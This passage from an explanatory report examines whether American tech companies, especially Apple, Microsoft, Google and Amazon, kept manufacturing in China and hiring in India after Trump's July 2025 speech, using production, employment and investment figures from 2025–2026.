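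In November 2025, less than two months after Trump announced the fee, Laura Ingraham of Fox News told him that America had plenty of talented workers. He disagreed, saying that the country lacked "certain talents" and that a company could not take people off the unemployment line and expect them to make missiles.

None of this contradicts the July passage. A president can want the best engineers to move to America and still object when American companies employ them in India. The fee's exemption for foreign students already in the country also fits his promise to graduates. But for an experienced engineer still in Bengaluru, the fee makes moving to America far more expensive and makes it more likely that the job stays in India.

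The administration has meanwhile been trying to sell India more American AI. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser who had signed the AI Action Plan, led the American delegation to a summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed a Biden-era export rule that put India in a "second tier". He offered new financing for developing countries that buy American systems, and a National Champions Initiative to integrate partner countries' companies into those systems. He did not mention American companies' hiring in India.

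Trump criticized hiring in India in the same speech in which he promoted AI exports, but selling AI to India is hard to separate in practice from hiring there. Kratsios promised AI that would work with local languages and local data, and American companies will probably need engineers in India to build and maintain it.

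## Have the companies stopped building in China and hiring in India?

The companies have not stopped doing either. As of late 2026, Apple's suppliers still make most iPhones in China, and multinational companies employ more people in India than they did when Trump spoke. Apple has moved a lot of assembly out of China, but much of it went to India, and the move began years before the speech. Apple has also started some production in Texas, but it is tiny compared with the amount the company has pledged to spend in the United States.

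### Whose factories are they?

Trump accused the companies of "building their factories in China". He was right about where the products come from, but "their" is misleading. Most American technology brands use contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, which make products in their own factories for other companies' brands. Tesla, which owns its car plant in Shanghai, is an exception.

Apple is typical. It wrote in its *Form 10-K* (2025), an annual report to American regulators, that outsourcing partners do a "significant majority" of its manufacturing, mainly in mainland China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. Partners based mostly in Asia do the final assembly of nearly all its hardware.

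This is a weak defence for Apple, which decides who gets its orders and can supply the machines. India exempts foreign companies from some tax when they provide equipment to their contract manufacturers there. In August 2026 the government proposed extending the exemption to 2041, a change Apple had lobbied for, according to Reuters' *India Proposes Extending Tax Breaks For Contract Manufacturing* (2026). But because Apple doesn't own Foxconn's factories in China, it couldn't close them even if it wanted to obey Trump. It could only move its orders elsewhere, and Foxconn could use the buildings for another customer.

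Two months before the speech, Fortune (2025) cited estimates from the investment firm Evercore ISI that China had 80% of Apple's production capacity and assembled 90% of iPhones. The 90% figure may be a little high, since Apple's suppliers made about 16% of iPhones in India in 2024, based on numbers Bloomberg published later. Either way, Trump's accusation about China was fair for Apple in July 2025.

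### From China to India

Apple's suppliers assembled about 55 million iPhones in India in 2025, up from 36 million the year before, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Now Makes About 25% of iPhones in India After China Pivot* (2026). Apple does not publish these numbers, and Bloomberg got them from unnamed people familiar with the matter. India's share was about a quarter of the 220 to 230 million iPhones made worldwide each year. Nearly all of the other roughly 170 million presumably came from China.

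The research firm Counterpoint, cited by Reuters, expected India to make 26% of iPhones in 2026, up from 6% four years earlier. So the share probably rose by about ten percentage points between 2022 and 2024, by another eight or so in 2025, and by very little in 2026. The 2026 change is uncertain because the figures come from different sources, and different methods could account for a gap of one or two points. *India's premium shift shields Apple from decade-low smartphone slump* (Hsiao, November 2026) still put India's share at roughly one in four.

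In May 2025, Trump said he had "a little problem" with Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. According to Fortune (2025), he recalled telling Cook that "we put up with all the plants that you built in China for years" and that the United States was not interested in Apple building in India. He also said Apple would be "upping their production in the United States" as a result of the conversation.

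Apple reduced its dependence on China, as Trump wanted in July, by making more iPhones in India, which he had objected to in May. His two complaints are consistent only if the phones have to be made in America. India's iPhone output grew by 53% that year. Some of that growth came before either remark, so it doesn't show that Apple defied him, but there is no sign that Apple pulled back afterwards. Kanchwala reports in *Apple To Raise India's iPhone Production Share To 30-35% Within Five Years* that an Indian official expects the country's share of iPhone production to reach 30–35% within five years.

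Other phone makers have made similar moves. IANS's *India emerges as primary alternative to China in global smartphone supply chain* (2026) summarizes a report by Times Kuwait, which put China's share of world smartphone production in 2025 at about 63% and India's at about 18%. Vietnam was the other main country to benefit from the shift away from China. India had become the largest source of US smartphone imports. Google was moving Pixel production towards India and planned to stop making some devices in China by 2027.

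Companies often kept their Chinese production while adding capacity elsewhere, a strategy known as "China plus one". China also remains a major source of chips and display panels, so a phone shipped from India to America can still contain many Chinese parts.

### What Apple has built in America

In February 2025, five months before the speech, Apple pledged to invest $500 billion in the United States over four years. According to Fortune, the plan included a server factory, a training academy in Michigan and more spending with existing suppliers, but no iPhone production.

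Apple raised the pledge to $600 billion on August 6, two weeks after the speech, as MacDailyNews' *Apple increases American commitment to $600 billion, announces ambitious program* (2025) reported. Trump announced his chip tariff the same day, and the exemption for companies building in America gave Apple a much more concrete reason than the speech did to promise more.

In July 2026 Apple said it would put more than $30 billion into American chip manufacturing. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Apple to invest $30 billion in US chip manufacturing*, reported that this money was part of the new $600 billion pledge, so adding the two would count it twice.

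The most visible result so far is in Houston, where workers assemble AI servers for Apple. In August 2026 Cook and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, opened a training centre for small manufacturers there. Apple said production of the Mac mini, a small desktop computer, would start at the site later in the year. Cook said the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the facility, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple's Tim Cook and Howard Lutnick open Houston manufacturing plant* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of the pledge.

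The plant belongs to Foxconn, Apple's contract manufacturer, which is also paying to build the Mac mini line, according to TechSpot's *Apple will begin assembling Mac Minis at Foxconn's Houston plant*. The Mac mini is still an example of what Trump asked for. A photograph in Apple's *People and Environment in Our Supply Chain* (2026), published that spring, shows workers assembling the same computer in mainland China. But the Mac mini sells far fewer units than the iPhone, which Apple has announced no plan to assemble in America.

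### Hiring in India

Trump was also right that American companies hired workers in India, and the practice has grown since. The best available measure is the number of people working in global capability centres. The trade body Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov counted about 1,700 centres and 1.9 million staff in fiscal 2024, the figures usually cited before the speech.

A later Zinnov report, described in IANS's *India's GCC industry records revenue of $98.4 billion in FY26* (2026), counted 2,117 centres with more than 2.36 million staff in the year ending March 2026. For calendar 2026, the research firm Everest Group estimates fewer staff, 2.2 million, but slightly more centres, about 2,200. The two firms evidently count differently, and the two Zinnov reports may not be fully comparable either. But even the lower staff estimate is 300,000 above the figure from before the speech.

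These firms have a commercial reason to be upbeat, since Zinnov advises companies on such centres and Awfis, its partner on the 2026 report, rents out office space. But their totals are close to the Indian government's. In July 2026 the government's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, said the centres employed more than 2 million people and were heading towards 2.3 million, according to IANS's *India hosts half of the world's GCCs, emerges as second-largest hub* (2026).

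Business Today's *At 5.1 lakh jobs, India's Global Capability Centre hiring boom* (2026) reported that India's global capability centres had their biggest year of hiring ever, with 510,000 jobs. That number probably includes replacements for people who left. Everest forecasts a net gain of only about 1 million jobs over the four years to 2030, or 250,000 a year, according to Business Standard's *India to add 800 GCCs, 1 million jobs by 2030* (2026).

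A new job in a capability centre also doesn't necessarily mean that a company has moved a job out of America. In an August 2026 survey by the recruitment firm Taggd and the Confederation of Indian Industry, 41% of the centres' outside recruits came from IT services firms, the largest source, and 32% came from other capability centres. When an Indian programmer leaves an outsourcing supplier to work directly for its American client, the centres' headcount rises by one, but the client may have had the same work done in India all along.

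Some companies have sold their operations in India. Business Standard reported that the American retailer Best Buy had sold its Indian operations to Tata Consultancy Services, and that the oil company BP had sold its finance operations there to Wipro. Both buyers are Indian outsourcing companies, so the work has probably stayed offshore in India under a different employer.

In a Taggd survey described in IANS's *52 pc of India's GCCs eye workforce expansion in FY27* (2026), 26% of centres expected to cut staff in fiscal 2027, while 52% planned to add staff. Automation is one likely reason for the cuts, and jobs lost to it do not return to the United States. Business Standard's *Indian GCCs turn to AI upskilling, reskilling in bid to be 'future-proof'* (2026) reported that AI was taking over many of the most junior jobs.

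### The largest American companies

The totals for the centres cover banks, retailers and manufacturers from many countries, but Trump was talking about American technology companies. Figures for each company would be a better test, but few are published. Apple gives one worldwide total, about 166,000 full-time equivalent employees in September 2025. Microsoft told investors it had about 228,000 employees in June 2025, 103,000 of them outside the United States. In December 2025 it said that more than 22,000 people worked for it in India, about a tenth of its staff. That single figure can't show whether its Indian workforce has grown or shrunk since the speech.

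The companies have been much more open about investment. Within five months of the speech, three of the largest announced Indian projects worth $67.5 billion between them:

| Company | Announced | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 | $15 billion over five years | An AI data centre hub in Visakhapatnam |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | $17.5 billion over four years | Cloud and AI infrastructure, training and running costs |
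| Amazon | December 2025 | More than $35 billion by 2030 | All its Indian businesses, including retail and cloud computing |

These plans make it hard to argue that the companies took Trump's remark as an order to retreat from India. They are weaker evidence about hiring, because a data centre costs billions of dollars but needs few permanent staff once it is running. Google's $15 billion may therefore create fewer lasting jobs than one large engineering office. Amazon did promise a million more jobs by 2030, but that figure includes seasonal work and jobs its spending would support at other businesses. Many of the jobs would be in delivery or retail, and Amazon could not move Indian delivery work to the United States.

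The announcements are also still pledges. They deserve the same caution as Apple's $600 billion.

### Profits in Ireland

Trump's complaint about Ireland concerns accounting more than factories or staff. An American company can transfer the rights to its software or designs to an Irish subsidiary, which then collects income from customers in many other countries. The profit appears in Ireland even when engineers in California did most of the work behind it. In 2024 the European Union's highest court ruled that Apple owed Ireland €13 billion in back taxes because Ireland had taxed two of its subsidiaries favourably. Apple also has real operations in the country. A filing by Apple (2026) with the Irish companies registry lists eight subsidiaries there, whose activities include research, manufacturing and sales, and Apple shows iMac assembly in Ireland. The filing covers the fiscal year that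 ended in September 2025, two months after the speech, so it is too early to show whether Apple has changed where it books its profits.

### Promises and factories in the United States

Trump measures success largely by what companies promise. At a rally in October 2026 he cited $21.2 trillion in investment commitments but, as IANS's *Trump says chips, medicines coming back to US* (2026) noted, did not separate announcements from money already spent. Spending on American factory construction was then running at $168.6 billion a year. At that rate, spending $21.2 trillion would take about 125 years, although the commitments presumably cover much more than factories.

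Scott Laing, an economist at the University at Buffalo, told Stanton in *TSMC Groundbreaking* that announcements, construction, production and jobs are separate measures, and that they were "somewhat conflicting" in late 2026.

Construction figures support Trump's case least. In October 2026 he said the United States was building more factories than ever, according to IANS's *Trump says tariffs bringing factories back to US* (2026). But annualized spending on factory construction had fallen from $246.5 billion in October 2024 to $202.7 billion a year later and $168.6 billion that month. Laing attributed the latest fall to the end of large chip and battery projects that companies had launched under President Biden's subsidy laws.

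Trump has a better case on production. *Industrin tar fart i Trumps USA* (Stenlund, 2026) summarizes an assessment The Economist published in August 2026. Industrial output rose at an annual rate of 4.5% in the first half of the year, the fastest since 2011 apart from the recovery after the pandemic. Carmakers accounted for about a quarter of the increase, and tariffs had led several of them to shift planned production to the United States. By one estimate, building data centres and power supplies accounted for nearly a third.

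Jobs came back more slowly. In March, *Trump promised a manufacturing boom, but factory jobs continue to decline* (Solman, 2026) contrasted the pledges Trump had won with disappointing employment figures. The Economist counted only about 31,000 new factory jobs in the first seven months of the year, after a loss of 315,000 over the previous three years. Almost all the new jobs were in aerospace or in industries linked to data centres and energy.

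The figures improved in the autumn. By November 2026, manufacturers employed about 12.68 million people, 117,000 more than at the low point in December 2025, according to Stanton. The White House can fairly claim a recovery during 2026, but it only brought factory employment back to about where it was in January 2025, when Trump returned to office. Employment was still below the 12.9 million of January 2023.

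The largest technology project also fits the July speech imperfectly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has pledged $265 billion for the United States and is expanding a campus in Arizona that opened in 2024. American companies will be able to buy more of their chips at home. But TSMC is a foreign company that began the project before Trump returned to office, and the project does not bring an American tech company's factory back from China.

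### What explains the changes?

Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without Trump's remark. Apple might have moved even more production to India, and Microsoft might have hired more engineers there, so a rising total doesn't rule out that the remark slightly reduced either one.

Apple's shift of iPhone production to India has much stronger explanations than Trump's remark. India's share of iPhone production grew from 6% to about 16% by the end of 2024, before Trump's second term began. Bloomberg linked the jump in 2025 to Apple's efforts to avoid tariffs on China. India was also paying manufacturers to raise production and use more local parts. Tariffs probably affected the pace of the shift, and the subsidies helped determine where production went, but the available figures do not separate the two effects.

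Lower wages explain part of the growth in Indian offices, though probably less than they used to. Nageswaran said the centres "first came to India for cost; they stayed for capability". He has an interest in saying so, but the IANS report on the centres partly supports him. By Zinnov's count, complex problem-solving makes up 38.1% of their work, and nearly half of them do at least as large a share of frontier work as their company's headquarters. Pay still matters for that work, because an advanced engineer also costs less in Bengaluru than in Seattle. Trump's H-1B fee may also have increased hiring in India.

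AI complicates the comparison in both countries. In India, it is removing junior jobs while creating demand for people who can build and run AI systems. In the United States, AI-driven spending on data centres is raising factory output, which looks much like a return of manufacturing in the totals. Laing told Stanton that it was "difficult" to credit the recovery to tariffs, because the Supreme Court had struck down the broadest ones and the recovery coincided with the AI boom. The effect of Trump's brief remark is even harder to isolate than that of tariffs, which companies actually paid.

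A better test would compare American companies' hiring in India with that of foreign companies, which Trump was not addressing. If only the American companies had slowed their hiring, the speech would be one possible reason. Everest Group says Korean, Japanese and Australian companies are "stepping up" their use of Indian centres, but its headline totals combine them with American companies.
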